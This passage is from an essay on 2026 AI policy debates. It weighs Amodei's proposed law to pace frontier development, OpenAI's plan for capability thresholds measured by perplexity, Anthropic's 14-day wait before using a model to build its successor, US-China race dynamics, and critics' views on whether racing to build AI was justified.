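- both countries pause;
- both race;
- both would rather pause, but each fears being the only one to do so;
- the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up.

In his reading, Amodei's plan assumes the last case and answers it with chip controls. But in the preprint, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would do it more harm, and cutting its chip supply does not change that belief. By this account, sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing would do more to bring about an agreement than anything else in the plan. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepted that America could not simply stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he had demonstrated it.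 Bauschard asked, for example, how a small advantage in models would become military domination.

The American labs disagreed on method. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement, and a general power to pace development. Hours later Altman and Brockman proposed that labs share standards under which AI could pass each capability threshold only with sufficient safeguards. They wanted to measure capability largely by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Their proposal did not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI's chief scientist had already admitted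 that perplexity is hard to compare between labs.

Both companies want rules so that a careful lab does not lose to a careless one. OpenAI relies on the labs to agree to them, while Anthropic relies on the law. Anthropic has the better argument, because the labs quickly revised their earlier voluntary promises. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted in October that OpenAI would soon find it difficult to get every frontier developer to agree.

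Amodei's proposed law would make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, as an experiment, and exempts safety research. Häggström, who wants development to stop altogether, called this inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Anthropic's wait also falls short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. If six more generations of Claude came after self-improvement took off, as Häggström supposed, six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, roughly the time Amodei thinks necessary.

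### Refutation or fulfilment

Karpf wrote in response to Amodei that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", since regulation shapes what companies find profitable. On this view, the labs' 2026 calls for a joint slowdown refute the 2015 premise that someone else would build it anyway. If several American labs and China might still agree to slow down, an agreement should have been easier when Google was far ahead and DeepMind's founders hoped to avoid a race. OpenAI's founders never sought one before starting a competitor.

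The opposite view is that the strategy has worked. In 2015 Altman planned to start the lab first and call for regulation afterwards. The 2023 open letter did not lead to a pause, but in 2026 the head of a leading lab asked for a slower pace and three of his main competitors agreed within two days. Amodei says that his "theory of change remains the same today", and that Anthropic influences rivals through hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices.

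Anthropic's influence probably explains part of the response. But the Hugging Face break-in had shaken Altman before Amodei wrote, and Hassabis had published his own proposal in July, so both might have supported a slowdown without Anthropic's example. Anthropic also influenced other labs much more than governments, whose help Amodei says is essential. And if Anthropic helped to speed up the race, it would need to bring about a fairly large slowdown just to undo that effect.

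Amodei came close to conceding this. He wrote in November that a race to the top works better for the leading company, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He added in a footnote that the approach still works to some extent for a company that does not lead. Mowshowitz emphasized this point because it weakens the case for being first. Amodei's best defence is his claim that time was of little use before models were capable enough to study. If so, hurrying in 2020 did less harm than hurrying now. But hurrying then also drew in more of the companies that now have to agree to a slowdown.

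Amodei has not entirely given up the old premise. In the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great and he believes careful developers can make it safe. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be made safe in this way. Mowshowitz wanted him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined, and suspected that he would not. The answer matters for the founding argument because a careful lab may be the best anyone can do if a universal pause is impossible, but if Amodei would refuse a pause that was possible, AI is coming partly because he and people like him want it to.
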